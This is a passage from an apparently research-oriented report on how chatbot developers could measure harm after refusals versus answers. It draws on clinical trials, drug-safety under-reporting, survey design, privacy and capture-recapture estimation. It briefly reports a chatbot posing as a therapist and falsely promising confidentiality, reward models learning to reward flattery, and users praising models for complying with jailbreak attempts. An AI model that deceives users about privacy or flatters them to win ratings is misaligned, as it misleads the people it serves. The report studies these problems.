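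The callers also measured displacement by asking whether patients had gone to another clinic or pharmacy. Among patients who had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% had sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. Displacement after a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the refusal was wrong, and someone who gets a bad answer may see no reason to look further.

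AI Consult ran invisibly for clinicians without access and recorded the warnings it would have given them. Penda's staff filed five safety reports about these clinicians' patients. In three cases, including one death, the hidden warnings might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. A developer could likewise run an old classifier silently alongside a new one and check both sets of decisions against users' later reports.

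In a later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients and again randomised the clinicians. Research assistants who were independent of Penda and did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and tried again every day if nobody answered. They lost touch with only 90 patients.

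A panel of family physicians then decided which patients had experienced a "treatment failure", such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing unplanned emergency care. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favored the AI group but was still compatible with no effect.

Even this careful follow-up could provide little evidence about rare harm. There were almost as many missing patients (90, including 61 from the AI group) as treatment failures in either group. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events would have required more than 100,000 patients.

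### Whom to ask, and when

The later trial lost so few people partly because the research assistants had recruited patients in person and excluded anyone unwilling or unable to take a follow-up call. Vaccine surveys show a similar pattern. *Self-reported adverse events after 2 doses of COVID-19 vaccine in Korea* reports response rates of 20% to 47%, depending on the vaccine, for a text-message survey that ran for seven days after vaccination. In *Participant-Centered Online Active Surveillance for Adverse Events Following Vaccination*, about 96% of 4,725 people completed the online surveys themselves, but they had already joined a clinical trial.

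A developer would probably learn more from a panel recruited in advance than from pop-ups. The developer could invite a random sample of users to join the panel for a few months, before anyone knows whose requests the model will refuse. If it waited until after a refusal, it would be asking for consent when people were most annoyed. It would also have to recruit the comparison group, people whose questions the model answered, under different circumstances.

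The developer should then follow up on randomly chosen refusals and completions, whether or not the user clicked a thumbs button. The people who agree and reply will still differ from those who don't.

In the earlier invented example, 4 of the 20,000 people refused each month come to harm. If the developer asked all 20,000 and got Penda's response rate, it would receive about 7,700 replies. That is enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, the share of respondents who asked another chatbot. But the replies would include only one or two of the four people harmed, even if they were as likely to respond as everyone else.

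How long to wait before asking depends on the outcome being measured. People remember what they did next better after two or three days than they do later, but harm from a combination of medicines may take longer to appear. Tang and colleagues found that opinions about a refusal can also change. A developer could reasonably copy the schedule of the later Kenyan trial, asking people on day 3 what they did and on day 14 about their health. The developer would then have to keep a way of reaching each person for two weeks.

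A developer could send everyone a few multiple-choice questions and request a fuller account only from people who report serious harm. Each stage would need its own consent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a smartphone system, v-safe, that works in two similar stages. *Reactogenicity of Simultaneous COVID-19 mRNA Booster and Influenza Vaccination in the US* explains that vaccinated people choose to join and receive regular text reminders to complete health surveys. *Receipt of mRNA COVID-19 vaccines preconception and during pregnancy* describes the second stage, in which staff phone adults who have reported a pregnancy and invite them to join a more detailed registry.

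### An example questionnaire

The following questionnaire is an untested example. The notification would read only "You have a short survey", in case someone else sees the phone. The first screen would explain who receives the answers and that neither answering nor declining affects the user's account. Every question would include a "prefer not to say" option.

| Question | If Claude refused | If Claude answered |
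|---|---|---|
| 1. Who was your medicine question about? | Me / someone else / nobody in particular (the survey ends) | Same |
| 2. What did you do next? Choose all that apply. | Asked a pharmacist or doctor / asked another chatbot / searched online / asked Claude again and got an answer / none of these | Followed Claude's answer / asked a pharmacist or doctor / asked another chatbot / searched online / none of these |
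| 3. What happened with the medicines? | Taken as planned / dose or timing changed / not taken / don't know | Same |
| 4. Did the person become unwell in the next 14 days? | No / yes, without medical care / yes, saw a doctor / yes, went to hospital / don't know | Same |
| 5. If they had medical care, did a doctor think the medicines were a cause? | Yes / no / don't know | Same |
| 6. Would you like to add anything? Please leave out names. | Optional comment | Same |
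| 7. May we see the conversation? | No (already selected) / only the question and the reply / all of it | Same |

The health questions have to be identical because the developer is comparing harm after a refusal with harm after an answer. Question 4 doesn't ask whether Claude was to blame, because most people couldn't judge that. Question 5 is needed because people also fall ill for unrelated reasons. Suppose 1 person in 100 goes to hospital for some other reason during those two weeks. Detecting the invented difference between 5 and 2 harms in 10,000 would then take about 1.8 million replies in each group instead of 61,000. A doctor's opinion would remove much of that noise, though it would miss injuries that nobody connected with the medicines.

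If someone reports being unwell, the app should immediately show how to get medical help. It should also make clear that nobody is watching the answers in real time.

### Where people look when something serious happens

Scheduled surveys reach only the people the developer selects, so everyone else needs a way to report harm when it happens. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the International Computer Science Institute and eBay studied how to design feedback tools. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback. They then asked 24 experts at eBay to evaluate a selection of the feedback tools, and tested their own prototype with 13 eBay users.

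Each user watched a video of an AI feature and imagined that something had gone wrong, such as a biased or inaccurate response. The researchers then watched the user try to report it. When the response was merely unhelpful, users readily chose the thumbs buttons. When the problem seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful response, some first skipped the thumbs and looked in menus for a reporting option or customer support. Others expected to tell the chatbot itself. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs and adding a separate "Report a problem" option.

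The evidence is thin. The participants were all over 35 and were imagining problems with a shopping site. eBay also funded the work, employed two of the four authors and reviewed the manuscript, although the Berkeley researchers ran the user tests. The finding is still plausible, and the separate option would take little effort to add. That option matters even more for reporting outcomes, because someone who falls ill a week after a refusal is unlikely to scroll back to the old reply and click thumbs-down.

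People can also miss the option they need because of how it is worded. The experts disliked technical labels, and existing tools used jargon such as "overactive refusal". Users would more easily recognise "It wouldn't help me". Participants understood "unsafe" mainly as physical danger, so the word would suit a report about medicines better than one about online harassment.

### Transcripts and withdrawal

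A transcript can help a reviewer judge whether an answer contributed to an injury, but it can also identify the person. Many participants in the eBay study expected their feedback to include the relevant exchange, and most thought a record of the session would help. One was unhappy because it was unclear how far back the record went. Most products that Frik and colleagues examined did not explain what data they sent with the feedback. Some sent the thumbs vote before the user could read the privacy notice.

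The safest default for outcome reports is to share only the general subject and the version of the refusal rule, as in the earlier proposal for encrypted replies. Users willing to share more should see the exact text before sending it. The developer could still link the report to a stored chat by other means, so it should also disclose in the consent form whether it will try.

Withdrawal conflicts with anonymity, because the developer can delete Maria's report only if it knows which one is hers. Patients in the first Kenyan study could withdraw until 15 days after the rollout ended, though none asked to. After that, the researchers had anonymised the data and could no longer remove anyone's records.

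A developer could give Maria's phone a random code that lets her find and delete her report without giving her name. Once the developer has published a total, it can't remove her answer from it, so the consent form should state the deadline for deleting her report. An "unsend" button is useful for mistakes but doesn't replace the option to delete a report later. The one in the eBay prototype disappeared after six seconds, and many participants didn't notice it.

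### Anthropic Interviewer

Anthropic already has a research tool for surveying people with their consent, called Anthropic Interviewer, which runs on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. Under the terms for sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic collects the person's answers, account data, and details such as the time of the session. It may combine the answers with aggregated summaries of how that person uses Claude, and analyse several interviews with the same person together to see how their views change.

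These features would suit research on outcomes. Researchers could interview Maria repeatedly, from the week of a refusal to several months later, which Anthropic Insights would not allow. The summaries might also show what kinds of requests she makes, without a researcher having to open her chats. Anthropic doesn't describe using the tool to study refusals.

Maria would have to trust several groups. Staff with a "need to know" can see the answers and the associated account data. Anthropic may share this information with selected outsiders, such as researchers or journalists, in line with the choices people make during the session. It may also publish answers without identifying details. Anthropic's Trust and Safety team may review an interview that appears to break the company's usage rules.

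This last condition could discourage honest reports. Someone who took illegal drugs after a refusal might reasonably worry that saying so would get her account flagged. A developer that wants such reports should promise not to use them against the person's account and list any exceptions before the first question.

The terms have also changed. For sessions in December 2025, Anthropic said it would store interviews for up to five years and remove the user's identity before its product and research teams read them. The page for newer sessions does not include the promise to remove the user's identity. People should therefore keep the rights they had when they answered unless they agree to new terms.

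### What can happen to stored reports

A court order can prevent a developer from keeping its promises about user data. The New York Times and other news publishers sued OpenAI over copyright and wanted it to preserve ChatGPT's output logs. In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused a request for wholesale preservation and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. In May, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

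OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and many customers who used its models through a programming interface. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. It no longer had to keep new data after 26 September, but in October it was still storing some data from April to September under restricted access. In November, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI was appealing a separate order to hand over 20 million randomly sampled conversations from 2022 to 2024.

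Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their conversations. A developer can do the equivalent for outcome reports by counting the answers soon after they arrive and then deleting them. A later court order can't recover deleted answers, although it could require the developer to stop deleting new ones.

A different risk is that a company may sell its users' data if it goes bankrupt. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, went bankrupt in 2026 and put its platform up for sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the company held conversations from more than 21 million US accounts. The data also included IP addresses and risk scores for users the company had flagged. Forty-two attorneys general objected, partly because the proposed deal did not limit how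 the buyer could use or resell the information.

The sale contract signed in November required a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent". Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed, and that the buyer made no privacy commitments for afterwards.

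Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Character.AI said that the new owner would keep the service running and needed the chats so that users could continue them, so this was not a sale to a data buyer. The sale excluded the accounts of users under 18. The court still had to approve it, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

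Outcome reports would be especially sensitive in such a sale because they link conversations to injuries. A developer could reduce the risk by having an independent research organisation hold the reports under a contract that requires their deletion if the developer is sold or goes bankrupt. The consent form should still mention court orders, because a court could also order the outside organisation to hand over the reports.

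### Minors, people in crisis and third parties

In the later Kenyan trial, a guardian had to consent for anyone under 18, and patients aged 12 to 18 also had to agree. That works when a parent has brought a child to a clinic. A teenager who asks a chatbot about self-harm may be hiding it from her parents, and a request for their consent would reveal it. Excluding under-18 accounts, as Character.AI promised to do in its sale, wouldn't protect her if she registered as an adult.

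A cautious developer would not send individual surveys to accounts that it knows or suspects belong to minors. It would then know less about a group it has particular reason to worry about, but it could get some of the missing information through clinics and child-protection organisations that already have rules for obtaining consent.

People in crisis present a similar difficulty. Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients who needed emergency treatment and those whose mental state prevented informed consent. A chatbot developer usually can't assess either. It should at least avoid putting a research request beside a crisis line number, because a distressed person might think they had to take part to get help. The request could come several days later and be easy to ignore.

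The developer also has to decide what happens if someone replies that she is still in danger. Nobody can call her back if the survey is anonymous, but if it isn't, she may fear that an honest answer will bring the police to her home. Either choice is defensible, but she needs to know before she answers whether the survey is anonymous.

Chatbots can create false expectations about the privacy of what users share. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The app should display the terms of consent as fixed text, and the model should refer users to that text and never improvise the terms.

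Some reports will also describe people who never agreed to take part. Maria might write that her husband gave her the painkillers, or a daughter might report that her elderly mother went to hospital. The mother may not know the report exists, in which case she can't withdraw it. Asking people to leave out names helps only partly. Penda trained its clinicians to keep identifying details out of their notes, but its data team still found possible identifying details in about 5 of every 10,000 notes.

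Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem, because the answer "someone else" reveals much less than a written comment like "my mother, who takes lithium". For written comments, software on the user's phone could flag names and addresses before the user sends them. If a developer wants a full account of the mother's illness, it should ask the user to invite the mother to give it.

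## Who reports voluntarily, and how does that distort the picture?

Suppose that in one year 1,000 people come to harm after a chatbot answers their questions, and another 1,000 come to harm after it refuses. Suppose also that 2% of the first group report what happened, but only 0.2% of the second. The developer would receive 20 reports of harm after answers and 2 after refusals, so answers would seem to be followed by ten times as much harm. Voluntary reports can mislead a developer in this way even if every report is true.

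Voluntary reports can also make a useless change look like a success. Suppose the developer reacts by refusing more often, and half of the people who used to be harmed after an answer are now harmed after a refusal. That leaves 500 people harmed after answers and 1,500 after refusals. Reports fall from 22 to 13, although 2,000 people are still being harmed.

The gap between the two reporting rates could arise entirely from whether people connect the harm with the chatbot. To report a harm, they must make that connection, know how to report it and take the trouble to do so. Suppose a quarter of those who make the connection know how to report, and a fifth of those take the trouble. If 40% of people harmed after an answer make the connection, 2% will report. If only 4% make it after a refusal, 0.2% will. Maria, the baker who asked about lithium, could easily fall ill without blaming a chatbot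 that had told her nothing. A simpler reporting form would bring in more reports of both kinds, but the ratio would still be ten to one. The questionnaire in the previous section avoids the problem by asking everyone whether they became unwell.

### How few people rate a response

Most people don't give feedback, even when it takes a single click. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. Their random sample of 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations, with about 36,000 turns. The developers clicked a thumbs button on about 200 turns (0.6%) and in about 2% of conversations.

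The researchers also used a Gemini model to judge whether each follow-up message showed the developer was pleased or annoyed with the previous response. It found a negative tone in about 7% of turns and a positive tone in about 1%, which together provided 13 times as many signals as the thumbs ratings. Human reviewers agreed with 75% of the labels they checked. Complaints may outnumber praise because developers have to explain what is wrong to get a better answer, but have no similar reason to say thank you.

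This method would work poorly for refusals because it needs a follow-up message, and a third of the conversations contained only one message from the developer. Someone who closes the window after a refusal leaves no thumbs-down or angry reply. The sample also left out anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, which would exclude people who tried the assistant a few times and gave up.

### What earns a thumbs-up

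*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict how users would react to a response, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up, and found several patterns that made the predictions a poor guide to quality.

Users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then rated the concrete answer that followed. The prediction models therefore favoured long answers over questions. This could be dangerous for medical requests, because the most useful response to Maria might be to ask which painkiller she has and how much lithium she takes.

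Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the prediction models learned to reward flattery. Chats that end in a refusal may not include that exchange.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings fairly well from the task alone. A developer that compared ratings of medical refusals with ratings of creative-writing refusals could likewise mistake a difference between tasks for a difference in the quality of the refusals, so it should compare ratings within one kind of request. Even within one kind of task, the prediction models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the chat.

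Nie and colleagues give no figures for these patterns, and people chatting with fictional characters may rate responses differently from people with medical questions. But Meta was concerned enough about the problem to use predicted ratings only as an extra score when choosing training examples, rather than training its chatbot directly on them.

Meta asked paid annotators whether each response they saw had wrongly declined a request. Because annotators judge whatever the company gives them, the results don't depend on which users choose to report. But annotators still can't tell what happened to the user afterwards.

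Users can also give high ratings to responses that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), users gave more favourable thumbs ratings than average to conversations in which Claude risked undermining their judgement or independence. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. Still, the finding gives developers reason to doubt that a highly rated response was safe.

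### Praise for not refusing

Users who praise a chatbot may be trying to influence it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines feedback that people give during a conversation, such as "Great job!" or a request to correct a mistake, in two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS. Many of the LMSYS users were testing and comparing models.

This kind of feedback is far more common than clicks. In 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards contained some. Most of it was negative, such as rephrasing a request or asking for missing information.

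In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. In the conversations the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. Many of the praised LMSYS responses came from jailbreak attempts, in which the user was encouraging the model to go further. A developer that counted this praise as evidence of good answers would be learning from the people its refusal rules are meant to stop.

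Refusals were rare, at about 2.5% of sampled responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat. They were about as common before praise as before complaints, so Liu, Zhang and Choi conclude that people complain mainly about poor answers. I think this is weak evidence that users accept refusals. Only people who kept typing could complain, and Kireyev found that refusals sometimes make people leave. The labels were also unreliable. GPT-4o-mini, which sorted the feedback for this analysis, detected only 36% of the feedback researchers had found by hand in a set of fully labelled conversations.

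### Can users tell a developer something its models can't?

Liu, Zhang and Choi also tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model rewrite LMSYS responses that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting again from the original request. An automated scorer without access to the complaint rated the complaint-based version higher only 19% of the time. Training on such rewrites helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

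Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback was useful and the scoring was at fault. They took 1,000 real complaints and had models revise the responses with and without seeing the complaints. A large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. A small model resolved it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without it.

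They then looked only at cases where the model fixed the problem with the complaint but failed without it. When asked which response was better, a strong AI judge chose the fixed one in just 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. The judge did worst on problems that a comparable model couldn't solve without help, and it tended to reward changes of style.

The figures for real complaints are weaker evidence because another model judged whether each revision had "resolved" the complaint. A model that has read the complaint before revising will naturally do better on that test, whether or not the user was right. Human checkers also agreed only slightly with those judgements. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers planted errors in good answers, so they knew what a correct revision required. Showing the large model the complaint raised its success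 rate from 86% to 96%. Telling it only that the response contained an error raised the rate to about 90%, which suggests that even a thumbs-down with no comment carries some information if the user is right.

For outcome feedback, this matters most when developers screen reports. A company that receives thousands of them will want to use a model to discard the implausible ones. If models are bad at recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves, the filter may discard the reports that contain something new. Maria, for example, knows whether she ended up in hospital, which no model could infer from the chat.

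Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about 48% of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were personal. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. A complaint about a refusal may likewise be justified without being a reason to change the rule for everyone.

### What drug safety has learned about missing reports

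Medicine has measured under-reporting better than any AI company. Many countries let doctors and patients report suspected side effects to a national database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with the side effects found by more intensive methods. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported.

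The variation between studies matters as much as the median. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of side effects went unreported, so ten reports could represent anywhere from about 56 cases to 500.

Even serious reactions often go unreported. Across studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median underreporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years were reported to the national system. Yet staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. A developer therefore could not safely apply one hospital's reporting rate to another hospital, let alone one product's rate to another product.

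Some of the reasons patients don't report side effects would apply to chatbot users too. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. Patients often didn't recognise a side effect or didn't know they could report it. Others assumed the authorities already knew about serious problems, or found reporting too much work. In the three studies that found a link with education, better-educated people were more likely to report. The findings on age conflicted.

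This research relies on people who choose to answer surveys, so it has the same selection bias it investigates. The largest study had a response rate of 6%, and none of the 13 studies described the people who didn't respond.

Professionals have other reasons for not reporting. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies, all of which identified lack of knowledge or training as a barrier. Thirty mentioned fear of blame, legal trouble or similar consequences, and 18 mentioned getting no response after reporting. A developer could at least tell people what it did with their reports, if it could reach them without identifying them.

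Changes in the rules also affect the number of reports. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, reports to the European database have grown mainly because consumers and other non-professionals reported more non-serious reactions after new legislation took effect in 2012. A chatbot company that added a prominent "Report a problem" button could see a similar rise without any increase in harm.

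### What a news story can do

In 2017, New Zealand's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) counted the side-effect reports that followed. In the five months before any news coverage, the national centre received an average of 6 reports a month. The average rose to about 26 during the months around three print and online articles, and to 79 during the period of four later television reports.

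The television coverage mentioned suicidal thoughts, and monthly reports of them rose to 24, from 0.4 before any coverage. One broadcast announced that more than 200 people had already reported side effects, so earlier reports were now prompting new ones. In the month before the television coverage and the three months after it, the centre received 24 reports in total, or 6 a month again.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice ordinary symptoms and blame the medicine. That is plausible because New Zealand's authorities said the versions were pharmaceutically identical. But we can't tell from report counts how many people felt worse because of the coverage and how many already had symptoms and learned where to report them.

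Chatbot companies face the same difficulty when a lawsuit or a death makes the news. Suppose the coverage raises reports of self-harm after chatbot answers from 6 a month to 79, and the developer tightens its refusal rule. When the coverage ends, reports fall back to 6, and the new rule appears to have caused the drop. Applying the rule to a random half of users first, as suggested earlier, would avoid this mistake, since both halves would see the same news.

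Publicity also affects which harms get attention. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, notes that striking events such as suicidal behaviour may be reported more readily than less conspicuous ones. Harm after a refusal is often inconspicuous, for example when someone delays seeing a doctor. Public databases of AI incidents have a similar bias. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies.

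### False and organised reports

Anyone can submit a false report. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration does not validate individual reports before adding them to its database. It quotes an earlier description of such a report as "a story, sometimes only a rumor", although many reports together can reflect reality. This depends on the reports being independent of one another.

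People who want a chatbot to refuse less have a motive to invent harm from refusals. Invented reports distort a count more when it contains few true ones. In the example at the start of this section, there were 20 true reports of harm after answers and 2 after refusals. If an online group submitted 20 invented reports about refusals, the count for refusals would rise to 22 and exceed the count for answers. Adding 20 invented reports about answers instead would only double the count for answers.

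The anonymous credentials described earlier would not stop 20 real users from agreeing to submit the same false report. A sudden cluster of similar reports would not prove fraud either, because genuine reports also arrive in clusters when a product fails or a news story breaks. To distinguish coordinated false reports from genuine ones, the developer would need evidence from outside the reporting system, such as hospital records.

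### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The largest difference is that drug databases collect reports of harm from medicines people took. They are not designed to record harm to someone who was denied a medicine, the equivalent of harm after a refusal. The 94% figure is therefore at best a rough guide to reports about answers, and it is of very little use for estimating reports about refusals.

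Harm from a drug is also easier to trace to its cause than harm from a chatbot's refusal. Patients usually know what they took, and the packet may list the side effects. Doctors and pharmacists can recognise reactions that patients miss, and patients themselves supplied only 9% of reports in 2014, according to Costa and colleagues. Few doctors would think to ask a patient whether a chatbot had recently refused to help.

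Researchers could calculate the 94% figure because they had a more complete count to compare with, often from careful monitoring of patients in a hospital or general practice. No such count exists for chatbots. Any reporting rate estimated for a chatbot would also go out of date quickly, because companies replace their models every few months, while a drug can stay the same for decades.

The US side-effect database can't be used to calculate the rate of a side effect because it has no reliable figure for how many people took each drug. Chatbot developers are better off in this respect because they know exactly how many requests their models refused and answered. If they could estimate the number of harms, they could calculate the rates.

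### Weighting, paid panels and bounds

The simplest correction is *weighting*, which counts each report as multiple people. If 2% of harmed people report, each report stands for 50 of them, and if 0.2% report, each stands for 500. In the invented example, multiplying 20 reports by 50 and 2 reports by 500 gives the original 1,000 harms in both cases.

The calculation works only because the example supplies the reporting rates. If the developer thought that 0.4% of people harmed after refusals reported it, it would estimate 500 harms instead of 1,000. Large weights also magnify the effects of chance and fraud. With 2 reports expected a year, about one year in seven would have none, and the estimate for that year would be zero. One false report would add 500 harms to the estimate.

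Developers can weight survey responses more safely because they know whom they invited. If people who write in Bengali answer half as often as people who write in English, developers can count each Bengali reply twice. This assumes that the people who wrote in Bengali and replied had outcomes similar to those who did not reply. The assumption fails if people who were hurt are more eager to answer or too ill to do so.

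The random panel proposed earlier would work better if the developer paid everyone who answered, whatever they said, because people without a grievance would also have a reason to take part. The developer must not pay extra for reports of harm, because that would encourage people to make them up.

The developer can also use the panel to estimate the reporting rate. Suppose the 1,000 harms after refusals occur among 5 million refused users. A panel of 50,000 of them would include about 10 who came to harm. If everyone answered accurately and 10 reported harm, the developer would estimate 1,000 harms overall, with a plausible range of about 480 to 1,840. The 2 voluntary reports would then imply a reporting rate of about 0.2%. At $5 a person, the panel would cost $250,000. The developer could use the rate to interpret later reports, but only until a product change or news coverage altered how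 often people report.

Without a panel, the developer can estimate bounds on the number of harms from a range of reporting rates it considers plausible. If between 1% and 5% of people harmed after answers report the harm, 20 reports mean between 400 and 2,000 harms. If the rate after refusals is between 0.1% and 1%, 2 reports mean between 200 and 2,000 harms. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the developer cannot tell from the reports which group suffered more harm.

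The developer can also work out what reporting rates a conclusion would require. Harm is more common after answers than after refusals only if people harmed after answers are less than ten times as likely to report it as people harmed after refusals. Staff can at least debate whether that is realistic, though they may find that they don't know.

### Estimating what nobody reported

If two separate channels collect reports, the overlap between them can help estimate how many incidents both missed. This method is called *capture-recapture* because ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

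Suppose users report 60 incidents and partner hospitals report 40, with 8 appearing in both lists. Users therefore reported 8 of the hospitals' 40 incidents, or 20%. If users report 20% of all incidents, their 60 reports imply a total of 300:

*total* = 60 × 40 ÷ 8 = 300

The two lists contain 92 different incidents, so about 208 would be missing from both. An overlap of 8 is small, and small numbers bias the simple formula upwards. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version that corrects for this:

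*total* = (60 + 1) × (40 + 1) ÷ (8 + 1) − 1 ≈ 277

Its 95% interval runs from about 136 to 417. Even that wide range allows only for chance and takes the method's assumptions for granted.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that compared hospital records with side-effect reports, lists those assumptions. All cases must be real and equally likely to be captured, and the population must not change during the study. The researchers must identify every case that appears in both sources. The sources must be independent, use the same definition of a case, and cover the same period and area. A developer with users worldwide and partner hospitals in one city could therefore compare only the reports from that city.

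Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If nurses encourage patients to report to the chatbot company as well, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low. Suppose 4 of the 8 shared incidents reached the company only because of such encouragement. Without it, there would have been 56 user reports and an overlap of 4, giving an estimate of 560 instead of 300. If people who have told a hospital see no need to tell the company, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

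A more basic problem is that some harmed people have no chance of appearing in either list. If half of all harmed people never connect the harm with the chatbot, they won't report it to the company or mention the chatbot to a doctor. The estimate of 300 would then cover only the other half, and the true total would be 600. People are especially likely to miss the connection when the harm came from a refusal, so capture-recapture may work worst on the harms that developers know least about.

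Adding data sources can help only partly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three, because a third lets researchers assess whether the other two are independent. Only one of the studies it reviewed used three. A third source would still miss the same people if it also relied on people making the connection.

### Matching reports without exposing people

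To find the 8 shared incidents, someone has to match user reports with hospital reports about the same person. Names or phone numbers would make this easy, but they would also link a hospital diagnosis to a chatbot account, and each organisation would then learn something the patient may have told only the other.

Removing names makes the matching less accurate, and a few errors can change the estimate a lot. If the developer missed 3 of the 8 matches, the simple estimate would rise from 300 to 480. If it instead found all 8 but wrongly matched 4 more pairs, the estimate would fall to 200. Two people of the same age who fell ill in the same week could easily be mistaken for one person.

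A trusted execution environment could do the matching. The company and the hospital would upload encrypted identifiers, and only the three totals would leave the environment. Patients would still need to agree to this use of their data, and those who refused would be missing from the overlap.

Even the overlap could reveal something if one organisation already knew about most of the cases. Adding noise at an epsilon of 1 would protect people, but the published overlap would then usually fall between 5 and 11 instead of being exactly 8. The noise alone could put the estimated total anywhere from about 220 to 480. Pooling several years of reports would enlarge the overlap and reduce the effect of the noise, but somebody would have to keep the identifiers throughout.

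## What can trusted partners and incident systems report that users cannot?

Maria may never tell a chatbot company that she fell ill, but if she goes to hospital, a doctor will measure and record the lithium level in her blood. Poison centres, crisis lines, banks' fraud teams and child-protection bodies also see harm in their work, and a developer could agree with some of them on what they will report. These trusted partners know things that users often don't, although they usually can't tell whether a chatbot was involved.

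### What partners see and what they miss

A US poison centre that takes a call about Maria records which medicines she took, how much and when. Its staff often call back later and classify the outcome on a scale from no effect to death. Chatbot developers have no comparable follow-up. A hospital can also establish whether lithium or a stomach bug made her ill.

Crisis line counsellors may hear what callers tried first, including a chatbot that refused to help or one that gave them the number, but they often don't learn what happens after the call. A fraud team can see that 40 customers lost money after receiving the same message, while the developer whose model wrote it may see only a polite payment reminder.

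The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for suspected child sexual exploitation. It learns of outcomes that a chatbot's logs would rarely contain. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes more than 800 reports in which an offender travelled to meet a child. NCMEC also knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who killed themselves after criminals threatened to publish their intimate images.

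Partners seldom know what the AI did. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, more than 133,000 of the 2025 reports pointed to generative AI but lacked enough detail to determine how anyone had used it. A hospital would have the same problem unless its staff asked patients a standard question, such as "Did you ask an AI chatbot about this beforehand, and did it answer?"

Partners also don't know how many people asked and came to no harm. A poison centre could partly get around this by putting the question to every caller, which would allow a *case-control study*. Suppose 250 callers had asked a chatbot about their medicines. The chatbot had refused 20 of the 50 who became seriously ill, and 40 of the 200 who didn't. The *odds ratio* compares the odds of a refusal in the two groups:

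(20 ÷ 30) ÷ (40 ÷ 160) ≈ 2.7

The 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 5.2, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the result wouldn't show that refusals made people ill, because chatbots refuse the more dangerous questions. The comparison would be much more informative if the developer had randomly assigned half its users to each of two versions of its refusal rule, and callers could say which version they had.

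### One report, step by step

The following is a proposal for how a partner's report could reach a developer, again using Maria.

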